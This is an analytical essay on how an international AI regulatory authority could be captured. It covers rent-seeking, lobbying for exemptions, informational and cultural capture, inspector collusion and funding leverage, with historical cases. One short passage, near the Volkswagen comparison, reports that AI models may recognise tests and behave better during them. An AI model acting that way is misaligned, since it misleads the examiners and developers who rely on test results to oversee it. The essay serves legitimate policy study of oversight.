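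The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles that researchers had collected themselves, but in only 3 percent of the 75 that came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. The patterns were also hard to recognise. Two people read each article, and before discussing their answers they agreed exactly on 21 articles and had no pattern in common on 35. Birhane and colleagues say that their study does not measure the extent of capture or show that any pattern changed a regulation. Many of the 27 patterns would not amount to capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because a company can exaggerate what its product does without influencing any regulator's decision. The study is more useful as a list of patterns for an authority to watch for.

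Verification contractors, which would check chips and safety cases on the authority's behalf, are a less obvious danger. They would have daily access to its staff and might want complicated rules that require more checking. Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed already doubted the independence of AI auditors. One pointed out that auditors attend and speak at the same events as the companies. The authority could replace a bad contractor only if a competent rival existed.

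### Why a company might ask for strict rules

A company can profit by lobbying for a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Suppose every applicant for a licence must spend $50 million on a safety case. A leading developer can easily afford this, but the expense deters a start-up that would have taken $400 million of the leader's profits. The leader can truthfully call the rule a burden, even though the rule leaves it $350 million better off.

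Such a company will usually need allies with better motives. Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, described the pattern in his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*. In Lee's version, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, bootleggers wanted to ban legal alcohol sales on Sundays because legal drink competed with their moonshine. Their profits might not have been enough to get a law passed, but Baptists wanted the same ban because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and they made a moral case for it.

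In AI, the Baptists are people who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be companies that expect to do well under the rules. The theory has no bearing on whether the Baptists are right, but it gives a reason to look closely at the details of a rule, which matter more to the bootleggers. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), Yandle wrote that a carefully constructed regulation can restrict competition while the public believes it serves only the public interest.

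Critics on the right and the left accuse AI developers of this. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that the company needs to keep its place in an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The charge gained force in October, when somebody leaked a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. The company's head of federal affairs replied that lawmakers had wanted to see its published proposals as a bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not persuaded and objected to both the bill's terms and the decision to circulate it.

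Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the company's position on other grounds. In a clip that the journalist Aaron Rupar (2026) posted in September, Amodei calls it strange that a private company is building this technology and adds, "I think the government and the public needs to have a stake." Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also thought companies could sincerely support safety rules. One doubted that regulation could do much to keep out newcomers when a training run already costs a billion dollars. The accusers may also be self-interested, since companies that oppose regulation benefit from calling it capture.

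So far, asking for rules has not been an easy way to get them. Amodei repeated the request to the federal government at the start of December, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside the company. This counts against the idea that leading developers can easily get the regulation they want, but it doesn't show why they want it. A company can both believe in a rule and profit from it, which would make it both a Baptist and a bootlegger.

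The content of a rule is better evidence of its supporters' motives than their own accounts are. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to spend money catching up. A developer that supports such a rule gives up very little. Its support for a ban on training runs above 10^27 operations would be more convincing if its own next model were the first the ban would stop. A treaty exemption for applicants with a good "track record" would deserve more suspicion than the ban itself, because only companies already at the frontier would have such a record.

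## How much would be spent on winning exemptions from a worldwide ban?

The better an authority enforces its ban, the more an exemption is worth. Suppose a company would earn $10 billion if it alone could train above the limit, but only $3 billion if a rival trained a similar model illegally. If one rival tries and the authority has an even chance of catching it, the exemption is worth $6.5 billion on average. If the chance is 95 percent, it is worth $9.65 billion. Better enforcement therefore makes lobbying for an exemption more attractive, even as it discourages cheating.

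Economists call this kind of lobbying rent-seeking, which means spending resources to obtain a rent rather than to produce something. It is hard to estimate how much to expect, because the standard theory predicts enormous spending but actual spending in American politics has been tiny.

### Where the idea came from

In the 1950s and 1960s, economists tried to measure the harm done by monopolies and tariffs and kept getting very small answers. Two estimates put the harm from American monopolies at 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national product. Gordon Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) starts from this puzzle. As Tullock retold the argument in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003), a firm that could earn a monopoly profit of $100 would be willing to spend $99 to get the monopoly. Its accounts would then show a profit of $1, and a statistician would conclude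 that the monopoly hardly mattered, despite the $99 spent on it. One leading journal rejected the 1967 paper as wrong, and George Stigler rejected it for another because the ideas were already well known.

Anne Krueger introduced the term "rent-seeking" in 1974 in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, apparently without having seen Tullock's article. She studied import licences in India and Turkey and noticed that the method of allocating them determined what people wasted. Where officials gave licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms built capacity they didn't need. Where every applicant got an equal share, too many small importers entered the business. Where officials used their own judgement, firms spent money on trips to the capital, bribes and jobs for officials' relatives. By the same logic, an AI authority that favoured companies with the most chips would encourage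 them to buy chips just to qualify.

Krueger estimated rents in India at 7.3 percent of national income in 1964, and rents from Turkish import licences alone at about 15 percent of national product in 1968. *Rent Seeking in India* (Mohammad and Whalley, 1984) estimated India's rents at 30 to 45 percent of national product for 1980–81. These figures measure the value of the rents, which equals the amount wasted in competing for them only if rent dissipation, the share of a rent's value that the contest uses up, is 100 percent.

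### Tullock's contest

In 1980 Tullock published a model that predicts how much of a rent contestants will spend competing for it. Corchón derives the model and many later variations in *The theory of contests*.

Suppose n companies compete for one exemption that is worth V to each of them. Company i spends x_i, all the companies together spend X, and the losers get nothing back. Each company's chance of winning equals its share of the total, as if every dollar bought a lottery ticket. Its expected gain is

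(x_i / X) × V − x_i

One more dollar raises the company's chance of winning by (X − x_i)/X². The company therefore keeps spending until that increase is worth exactly the dollar it costs:

V × (X − x_i) / X² = 1

Identical companies all spend the same amount, x, so X = nx. Substituting this into the condition gives

x = (n − 1)V / n²

X = (n − 1)V / n

With five companies and a prize of $10 billion, each company spends $1.6 billion, for a total of $8 billion, or four-fifths of the prize. A one-in-five chance of $10 billion is worth $2 billion, so each company expects to come out $400 million ahead, and none has a reason to drop out. They would all do better if each spent $16 million, because their chances would be the same. But then any one of them could raise its spending to $800 million and win more than nine times out of ten.

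The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Contest for one exemption | Total spending |
|---|---|
| Two equal companies, $10 billion each | $5 billion |
| Five equal companies, $10 billion each | $8 billion |
| Ten equal companies, $10 billion each | $9 billion |
| Five equal companies, money half as effective (r = 0.5) | $4 billion |
| Five equal companies, money a tenth as effective (r = 0.1) | $0.8 billion |
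| One company with $10 billion at stake, four with $2 billion | $1.9 billion |

The r in the table is a returns parameter. Tullock's model raises each company's spending to the power r before comparing it with the others', and total spending becomes r(n − 1)V/n. If r is close to zero, the authority decides almost entirely on things that money can't change. Clear technical criteria should push r down, though nobody can measure it in advance. If r is above 1, the biggest spender has a disproportionate advantage. At r = 1.25, five equal companies use up the whole prize. Beyond that the formula breaks down, because the companies would expect to lose money by taking part. In the extreme case, where the highest spender always wins, they use up the full value on average, according to Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*

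The last row of the table is probably the most realistic, because an exemption would be worth most to whichever company was furthest ahead. The leader spends about $1.5 billion and wins 81 percent of the time, while each of the others spends only about $90 million. Companies with still less at stake would not compete. If two companies each had $10 billion at stake, for instance, they would spend $5 billion between them, and no company that valued the exemption at less than $5 billion would enter. So low spending on exemptions would not prove that the authority was hard to influence, because companies might also spend little if they all knew who was going to win.

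Some of the spending could also be useful. If a company could improve its chances of an exemption only by making its model safer, the contest would work like a research prize, and the authority might even want companies to spend more. If hiring the director's former deputy worked just as well, companies would spend much of the money on that instead.

### Shorter exemptions and higher fees

In the basic theory, making exemptions temporary spreads lobbying spending over time without reducing the total. *Enduring Rents* (Aidt and Hillman, 2008) shows that if contestants together spend the full value of what is at stake in each contest, then over repeated contests they spend the full value of the rent, however insecure the winner's position is.

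Suppose the exemption brings in $1 billion a year, and companies value each year's money at 90 percent of the previous year's. A permanent exemption is then worth $10 billion, and five equal companies spend $8 billion between them competing for it at the start. If the authority reopens the contest every year, they spend $800 million each time, which has the same present value of $8 billion.

Temporary exemptions have a large advantage if the authority later stops granting them. Applicants for a permanent exemption spend all the money before it is granted, so abolishing it later saves none of that money. If they compete for exemptions every year instead, ending exemptions after five years would prevent about 60 percent of the total spending.

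Charging for the exemption would make it less valuable to win. A $9 billion fee would leave $1 billion to compete for, so the five companies would spend $800 million instead of $8 billion. Krueger used similar reasoning to argue that import quotas do more damage than equivalent tariffs, since a tariff leaves importers no licences to compete for. But a fee that high would give the authority a strong financial reason to grant more exemptions, even though its job is to prevent dangerous training runs.

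### Why is there so little money in politics?

Tullock noticed that actual political spending was far below what his model predicted. In 1972, when American campaigns cost about $200 million, he asked why companies spent so little to influence a government whose decisions were worth hundreds of billions. This gap is now called the Tullock paradox.

The figures in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) make it look even stranger how little is spent on political influence. Defence companies and their employees gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. The sugar industry gave $192,000 in 1985 and kept a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. At the sugar industry's ratio, a $10 billion exemption would cost less than $400,000. Legal limits don't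 explain the gap, since only 4 percent of contributions from political action committees were at or near the maximum. AI companies' spending on lobbying fits the same pattern.

Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that most donations aren't investments. About 21 million Americans gave an average of $115 each in the 2000 elections, presumably because they cared about politics, much as people give to charity. The working-paper version, *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, adds that donations have not risen appreciably as a share of the economy in over a century, although government has grown enormously. Donations also seem to buy little influence. In nearly 40 articles on votes in Congress, about three-quarters of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant or in the wrong direction. When the researchers compared the same legislators over time, the effect disappeared.

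This is good evidence about Congress, but I would not expect it to apply to a world authority. Legislators can ignore an industry's money because small donors supply most of what they need, and because their voters and party will punish them for breaking with them. The authority's director would have neither protection. But the director would also have no campaign to fund, so companies would instead offer future jobs, technical help or the backing of a powerful government, none of which would appear in donation records.

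Tullock had two explanations of his own, which Hillman and Ursprung defend. One is that democratic politicians have to hide the favours they do. Voters would notice a pay rise for bus drivers, for example, so politicians instead create more driving jobs by running nearly empty buses. Much of the money is spent on running the buses, which leaves a smaller prize for the drivers to lobby for. This would apply only partly to the authority. A bare exemption for one developer would be conspicuous, at least to its rivals, but the authority could disguise the favour as a technical ruling on how to count operations or chips. Such a disguise would cost the developer almost nothing, so the prize would hardly shrink.

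The other explanation is free riding, which cuts total spending sharply when the prize benefits a whole group. In the simplest version of the model, if each member of one group has v₁ at stake and each member of the other has v₂, the two groups together spend v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂), however many members they have. The exemption discussed earlier was worth $10 billion to one developer and cost each member of the public $5, so in this model the two sides together spend about $5 and the developer is almost certain to win. The $5 is not a realistic estimate, but the example shows that free riding can reduce the waste while making the decision worse. In lobbying a world authority, free riding would restrain the public far more than the developers, because each developer would be seeking an exemption for itself.

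Hillman and Ursprung expect more rent-seeking in autocracies, where favours need less disguise and individuals can seek them for themselves. They also cite earlier work suggesting that people spend more on seeking rents when one person hands them out than when a committee does. This is a reason to let the board rather than the director decide on exemptions.

Estimates of what companies would spend to win a $10 billion exemption run from under $400,000, at the sugar industry's ratio, to $8 billion in Tullock's contest. Most restraints on spending in Washington would be weaker at a world authority, so companies would probably spend a larger share of the prize there. The main restraint would be unequal stakes, which should not reassure anyone worried about capture. Hundreds of millions of dollars seems reasonable, but it is only a guess.

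### Tariff exemptions and political donations

The best statistical evidence on who gets exemptions comes from the tariffs that the first Trump administration imposed on Chinese goods from 2018. Importers could ask the US Trade Representative to exempt particular products. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined 7,015 of these applications. The office approved 1,022 of them, or 14.6 percent.

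An increase of one standard deviation in a company's donations to Republicans, relative to its size, raised its chance of approval by 3.9 percentage points. The same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.4 points, and in lobbying expenditure raised it by 2.2 points. The penalty for giving to Democrats is the most telling result. Lobbying might help because it gives officials useful information, but it is hard to see how a donation to Democrats makes an application less informative.

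Approval raised the median company's market value by about $51 million. Politics influenced the decisions, but applications that met the official criteria were also more likely to succeed. The researchers estimate that approvals would have been only about 10 percent lower without political spending. That figure is net of the exemptions that companies lost because of their donations.

These companies were not really playing Tullock's game, because Fotak and colleagues deliberately used donations from the 2016 election cycle, before companies could have known what the tariffs would be. Officials seem to have rewarded past supporters and punished past opponents, which no company could have planned for precisely. The researchers suggest that this risk may help explain the Tullock paradox, since donating to one side can hurt a company if the other side wins. A developer seeking an exemption from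 a world authority might be similarly wary of helping the US government if the Chinese government also had a say.

The Commerce Department ran an exemption process for steel and aluminium tariffs at the same time, with an inspector general overseeing it. The researchers found no link between donations and approvals in that process. Oversight may be the reason, but the two processes also differed in agency and products. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers add that their findings cover a single administration.

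### Whales and strawberries

The effect of an international ban depends heavily on who grants the exemptions. The International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in the mid-1980s, but the 1946 whaling convention lets each government issue its own permits to kill whales for scientific research and set the number that may be killed. The commission's scientists can criticise a permit but cannot refuse it. Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic in 1987 and killed more than 6,700 minke whales there over 18 years. A second programme, which started in 2005, roughly doubled the annual target to about 850 minke whales and added fin and humpback whales.

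In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits for this second programme were not "for purposes of scientific research". Japan stopped the programme, started a smaller one the following year, and left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling in its own waters. An AI treaty that let each government exempt its own research or military models would encourage the same behaviour, and there is no court above the illustrative authority to rule against such exemptions.

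Methyl bromide, a fumigant that farmers used on crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries had to stop using it by 2005 except for "critical uses". A government had to nominate each use and show that no technically and economically feasible alternative existed, that losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market, and that somebody was researching substitutes. An international technical committee reviewed the nominations, and the treaty's members then approved amounts for particular years.

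The exemptions obtained by the United States shrank almost every year, from about 9,500 tonnes in 2005 to about 235 tonnes in 2016, a fall of more than 97 percent. The country then stopped asking for exemptions for growers. The early results had looked like a failure, because the 2005 exemptions equalled 37 percent of the country's 1991 consumption, while the limit in the two years before the ban had been 30 percent.

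This was only partly due to the design, because farmers also gradually found other fumigants and methods. But the same treaty also exempts methyl bromide that exporters and quarantine officers use to kill pests in traded goods, with no cap and no regular approval by the members. Worldwide use for those purposes stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year. Substitutes are harder to find for quarantine, which accounts for some of the difference, but there was also much less pressure to look for them.

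The exemptions that shrank were the ones that expired, that applicants had to justify again to outside experts, and that required a search for alternatives. An AI authority could copy these rules, but expiry would achieve less. A farmer has to stop fumigating when a methyl bromide exemption ends, but a company would still have the model it trained under an exemption, so the authority would also need the power to limit the model's use.

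## Can the authority be captured through the evidence it receives?

Informational capture is influence gained by controlling the evidence on which a regulator decides. An official who takes no bribes, wants no job in industry and applies the treaty exactly can still decide wrongly if the applicant chooses what the official sees. Governments that wanted an exemption for methyl bromide, for instance, had to convince outside experts that no alternative existed. That rule works only if the experts can find out when the claim is false. An AI authority would be especially exposed to informational capture, because the companies that train frontier models know far more about them than anyone else.

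### What the applicant leaves out

The simplest method is to withhold bad news. An argument the economist Paul Milgrom published in 1981 suggests that this can fail. Suppose companies can't forge test results but can keep quiet about them, and everyone knows that each company has tested its model. The company with the safest model will publish its results, because otherwise people will assume that its model is only average. That lowers the average among the companies that haven't published, so the next safest publishes too, and so on until only the company with the least safe model has nothing to gain by publishing. An examiner can then treat silence as an admission of bad results.

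The argument fails if a company might honestly have nothing to report. An examiner who doesn't know whether a test took place can't tell a hidden failure from a test that nobody ran. The authority would therefore do better to require particular tests than to require companies to disclose whatever tests they ran.

Selective reporting is harder to catch, because every document in the file may be true. Suppose a dangerous model passes any given safety test half the time, and the examiner requires five passes. The model would be approved about 3 percent of the time if the developer had to name its five tests in advance, but more than 99 percent of the time if the developer could run 20 tests and submit the best five.

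Volkswagen used software to cheat emissions tests on its diesel cars. Carmakers seeking approval in the United States generally test new models themselves, on rollers in a laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats some of the tests. The software recognised a laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emissions controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen sold about 11 million cars with this software worldwide.

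The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, exposed the problem by paying engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on real roads. Two were Volkswagens, which emitted 5 to 35 times the limit. The company blamed technical faults for more than a year, then confessed in September 2015 after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models.

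Volkswagen deceived American regulators but hadn't captured them, and they acted once they had the evidence. Europe's experience looks more like capture. Carmakers there could choose which national authority would approve a model for the whole European Union, and they chose and paid the laboratories that tested it. By 2011 the European Commission's own scientists had reported that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. A European Parliament inquiry later blamed both the Commission and national governments for failing to act.

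### Too much to read

A company can also overwhelm a regulator with detail. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this happens in the United States, where an agency must consider everything that people submit about a proposed rule, however long it is. Letters, calls, technical comments and petitions pile up. Groups with little money can't pay engineers and lawyers to read it all, so they drop out, and the agency loses the people who would have told it which parts to ignore. At 300 pages a day, one examiner would need about six months to read a 40,000-page safety case, and AI has made such documents easy to write.

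Wagner argues that information capture can work on officials who are determined to resist it, and can happen even when companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone. Information capture without intent would fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, but the decisions could be just as bad. One of Wagner's remedies is for courts to defer less to an agency when only one side took part in making the rule. The illustrative authority has no court above it, so Wagner's proposal to appoint advocates for the missing groups would be easier to copy.

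*Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), by Wagner and two colleagues, measures the imbalance between industry and public interest groups in the making of EPA limits on toxic air pollution from more than 100 industries. Before proposing a rule, the agency had an average of 84 informal contacts with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. Industry then supplied about 81 percent of the formal comments, and public interest groups 4 percent. Changes made after the comment period favoured industry by four to one. Some of those changes may have been justified, since companies sometimes point out real mistakes.

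*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) found a different pattern. The researchers collected public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten US federal agencies, which left 2,664 comments after they removed duplicates and very short ones. They used language models to find the sources each comment cited, then compared six types of commenter.

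In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and government bodies 2.2 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, also cited more than companies did. About 42 percent of citations to research were to preprints, papers that have not yet passed peer review. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work. 38 organisations, including universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations.

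Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. That seems right about citations, but the study is a weak test of flooding. It excluded appended reports, where a company would put most of its technical detail, and its adjustment for length hides any advantage from writing more. A company's unpublished test data might be very influential without adding any citations. The study also leaves out private contacts like the EPA's, and it couldn't measure whether the comments influenced anyone.

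### Experts who think alike

Officials may read all the evidence and still misjudge it because they share the industry's assumptions. The law professor James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls this cultural capture. He argues that regulators are more likely to accept the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. In 2010, for example, an executive at a large financial company introduced himself to a visitor he took for a member of the new consumer protection bureau. "No, I'm one of you," replied the visitor, who worked for the company's bank regulator.

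Kwak supports this with laboratory experiments. In one, people gave more money to members of their own group even though the groups meant very little. In another, people made more generous offers to players whom the experimenters had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz. These experiments show that group loyalty and status can sway people, but not how much they sway a trained official making an important decision. Kwak admits that proving cultural capture decided a policy will usually be impossible, because people always have several reasons for their beliefs. For example, American bank regulators before the 2008 crisis may have identified with bankers or simply believed in free markets. Kwak later told ProMarket that he thought cultural capture had become less common.

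An AI authority would have to hire many of its examiners from frontier developers or from the small research community around them. Some would judge the work of former colleagues using tests they had designed together. If those tests missed an important danger, perhaps nobody on the staff would be inclined to notice. The bias could also run against industry. Critics have accused the EPA of being too close to environmentalists, and examiners who joined the authority because they feared a catastrophe might dismiss good evidence that a model was safe. The Tobin Project volume on preventing capture summarises Kwak's remedies, which include official devil's advocates and a wider range of independent experts.

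### The price of an inspector's silence

Sometimes an inspector finds decisive evidence, and the company can only hope that the inspector doesn't pass it on. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a working paper by the economists Laffont and Tirole (1988; published as an article in 1991), models this situation. A legislature relies on an agency to find out whether a firm has low costs, which the firm would like to hide. The agency doesn't always find proof. It can't forge proof, but it can hide what it finds and report that the search failed.

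In a simplified version for the AI authority, an inspector finds proof of a dangerous flaw, and reporting it would cost the developer R. The developer would pay up to R for silence. Side payments lose value on the way, however, because the two sides have to hide them, they risk prison, and the inspector may have a conscience. Each dollar of benefit to the inspector therefore costs the developer 1 + k dollars, so the inspector can receive at most R/(1 + k). If the authority pays a reward of w for reporting the proof, the inspector will report it as long as

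w ≥ R / (1 + k)

If R is $1 billion and k is 1, the reward has to be at least $500 million. No public body would pay that, so the authority would have to change something else:

| Situation | Smallest sufficient reward |
|---|---|
| R = $1 billion, k = 1 | $500 million |
| Side payments are harder to make (k = 9) | $100 million |
| Five inspectors each hold the proof | $100 million |
| The finding costs the developer only $100 million | $50 million |

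Financial checks and criminal penalties would make side payments harder. A ban on taking jobs in industry would too, but *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) finds that it is usually more efficient to allow or forbid such jobs depending on what the regulator reported. For instance, the authority could let inspectors join a developer only if they had reported against it.

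With five inspectors, the developer has to bribe all five to stay silent, because any one of them could claim the reward. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, also find that dividing tasks among several regulators can protect against capture. Having five inspectors would offer much less protection if they all worked from the same data supplied by the developer.

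The measure in the last row of the table reduces discretion by making less depend on what the inspector reports. For example, the authority might require a repair and a short delay instead of cancelling the licence. Laffont and Tirole expect organisations to respond to the threat of collusion by lowering the stakes like this, even if it makes them somewhat less efficient. However, developers would then have less reason to avoid dangerous flaws in the first place. A ban with no exemptions would go further because there would be no safety finding to suppress, although somebody would still have to measure the size of the training run.

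Laffont and Tirole also found that groups have more power when they want information hidden, and that two groups with different aims may want the same information hidden. Suppose an inspector learns that a model has discovered a serious flaw in widely used software. The developer wants to keep its licence, and a security service wants to exploit the flaw, so both would prefer the inspector to say nothing.

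Their model assumes that the legislature wants the truth, which they call an oversimplification. The authority's board might not want the truth if it would embarrass a powerful member. Even if the board is honest, a developer can keep the inspector from ever finding the proof, which is cheaper than paying the inspector R/(1 + k).

### Intelligence from member states

The authority would also depend on evidence from governments. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, gets information from the states it inspects and from other states' intelligence agencies, and both sources have caused problems.

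An inspected state can stop cooperating. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told its board that the agency had been unable to verify Iran's nuclear programme for over a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*. He called the lack of information a serious proliferation concern. Everyone can see when a state stops cooperating and draw conclusions from it, but the agency can't force the state to resume.

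Other states can choose what to share, and when. Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in September 2007, but the IAEA did not receive American intelligence about the site until April 2008, when the building no longer existed. In 2015 the agency concluded that Iran's work on a bomb had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. Israeli agents later took a large archive of nuclear files from a warehouse in Tehran, and a hawkish American think tank used it to challenge that conclusion (FDD 2019).

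Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal, claims that information from third parties lay behind almost all of the IAEA board's findings that a state had broken its inspection agreement. Russia has an interest in saying so, but Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, also complained that specialists were changing the inspection system without explaining the changes to member states. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* argues that Iran's verbal attacks on the agency threaten its credibility even though Iran overestimates or misrepresents what the agency can do.

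The evidence that states have fed the IAEA false information is more limited. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* doubts that some of the material on Iran is authentic but says there is no proof of fabrication. In the clearest known case, the agency caught the forgery and told the UN Security Council in 2003 that US-supplied documents about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The agency also does not always side with the accusers. After inspectors found uranium at Marivan, the Iranian government blamed a foreign-run mine and laboratory. The agency called this explanation "possible" and said in May 2023 that it had no further questions about the site, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*.

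Refusing intelligence from member states would probably be worse than accepting it. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton 2014) calls intelligence sharing risky but critical to verifying arms control agreements. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) found that when the IAEA became better at keeping secrets, states shared more and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Sharing also gave those states some subtle leverage over the agency.

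This leverage doesn't require anyone to lie. Suppose two rival alliances each hide five data centres, but only one alliance has satellites good enough to find the other's. If that alliance reports all five, the authority will close them on accurate evidence and leave the reporting alliance's own five running. To enforce the treaty evenly, the authority would need its own satellites or good intelligence from both sides.

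### Who tests frontier models?

Most of the safety evidence on frontier models comes from the companies that build them. These companies design and run many of the tests and publish results in reports called system cards. Publicly funded government institutes in Britain and the United States also test some models before release, but largely by agreement with the developers.

Private evaluators depend on developers for access even when they take no fee. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has said that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, so readers can't know what the company would have refused to approve. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice calls for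 developers to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions, but lets the developers choose the evaluators.

Volkswagen's engineers had to program cars to behave differently during tests, but AI models may also do this on their own. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. A model that behaves better during tests could mislead both an examiner and its own developer.

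Defenders of industry's role reply that regulators need what companies know, which is also an argument for giving industry seats in national delegations to Codex Alimentarius, the UN food-standards body. They have a point. Tran and colleagues cite a survey in which 115 former EPA regulators valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. An AI authority that ignored developers' evidence would often be guessing. Most of that evidence is probably accurate, since a developer caught lying would struggle to get its next licence. But accurate evidence can still mislead, as it did when Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their laboratory emissions tests but polluted far more on the road.

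The better response is to change who chooses and pays the evaluators. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in an experiment with several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. An AI authority could assign evaluators in the same way, but so few people are qualified to test frontier models that many of them would already have worked with the applicant.

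## Does whoever pays for the authority control it?

Evaluators paid from a central fund still depend on whoever controls the fund. The authority would also need money for inspectors, satellites and lawyers. A payer has strong influence over the authority when the authority could not easily replace the money and the payer would lose little by withholding it.

International bodies have five main kinds of finance, and each gives a hold to somebody different:

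| Kind of finance | Who gains a hold | How the threat to stop paying works |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory dues | The governments with the largest shares | Pay late or not at all, and keep most of the benefits of membership |
| Voluntary gifts | The largest donors | Give less next year, which breaks no rule |
| Earmarked funding, which donors give for purposes they choose | Each donor, over the work it pays for | Move the money to another programme or organisation |
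| Fees from regulated companies | The companies as a group | Apply less often, or lobby against renewing the fees |
| Its own income or endowment | Nobody outside, once the money is in place | No payer can make the threat, though income may still fall |

### Dues that governments don't pay

Compulsory dues are hard to collect from a powerful state. The United States owed the UN $4.26 billion at the end of September 2026, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). Its share of the UN's regular budget is 22 percent, and China's is 20 percent. The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt* reports that Secretary-General Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" because of unpaid contributions, and that the UN has made large cuts. Under the UN Charter, a member whose arrears reach two years' dues can lose its vote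 in the General Assembly, but a permanent member of the Security Council keeps its veto.

Inspectorates are cheap, so a single government can starve one of funds by withholding a sum it would hardly notice. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is missing about €21 million, a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because the United States hasn't paid, and it may have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). A government may withhold money without being hostile to the agency. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, points out that the State Department had identified two of the agencies affected by funding limits as directly advancing American national security.

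The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which oversees anti-drug rules in sport, is a better test of the threat because the US government attached a demand to its money. The US first withheld its dues in 2024, after a dispute over positive tests by 23 Chinese swimmers. It withheld $3.6 million, about 6 percent of WADA's budget (KSL's *Squabble grows as US government holds back 2024 funding*). A law signed in February 2026 blocks further payment until outside auditors show that WADA's governing bodies are doing their duty (Steptoe's *US Tensions with WADA Continue Against an Olympic Backdrop*).

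*WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (Mile A Minute, 2026) reports that the total withheld from WADA has reached $11.4 million. The Olympic movement matches what governments pay, so each dollar withheld can cost WADA two. According to *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026), the agency has reduced research funding and left posts empty, and its own risk committee now considers finances the agency's biggest risk.

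WADA still rejected the audit, arguing that it is already audited enough (Associated Press, 2026, *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand*). Its budget for 2027 is 8.5 percent larger than this year's. In November its board also approved limits on host countries' anti-doping bodies' power to choose which athletes to test at future Olympics, although the United States hosts the Games in 2028. So withholding 6 percent of the budget has done damage but hasn't won the main concession. A state that paid 40 percent might win it.

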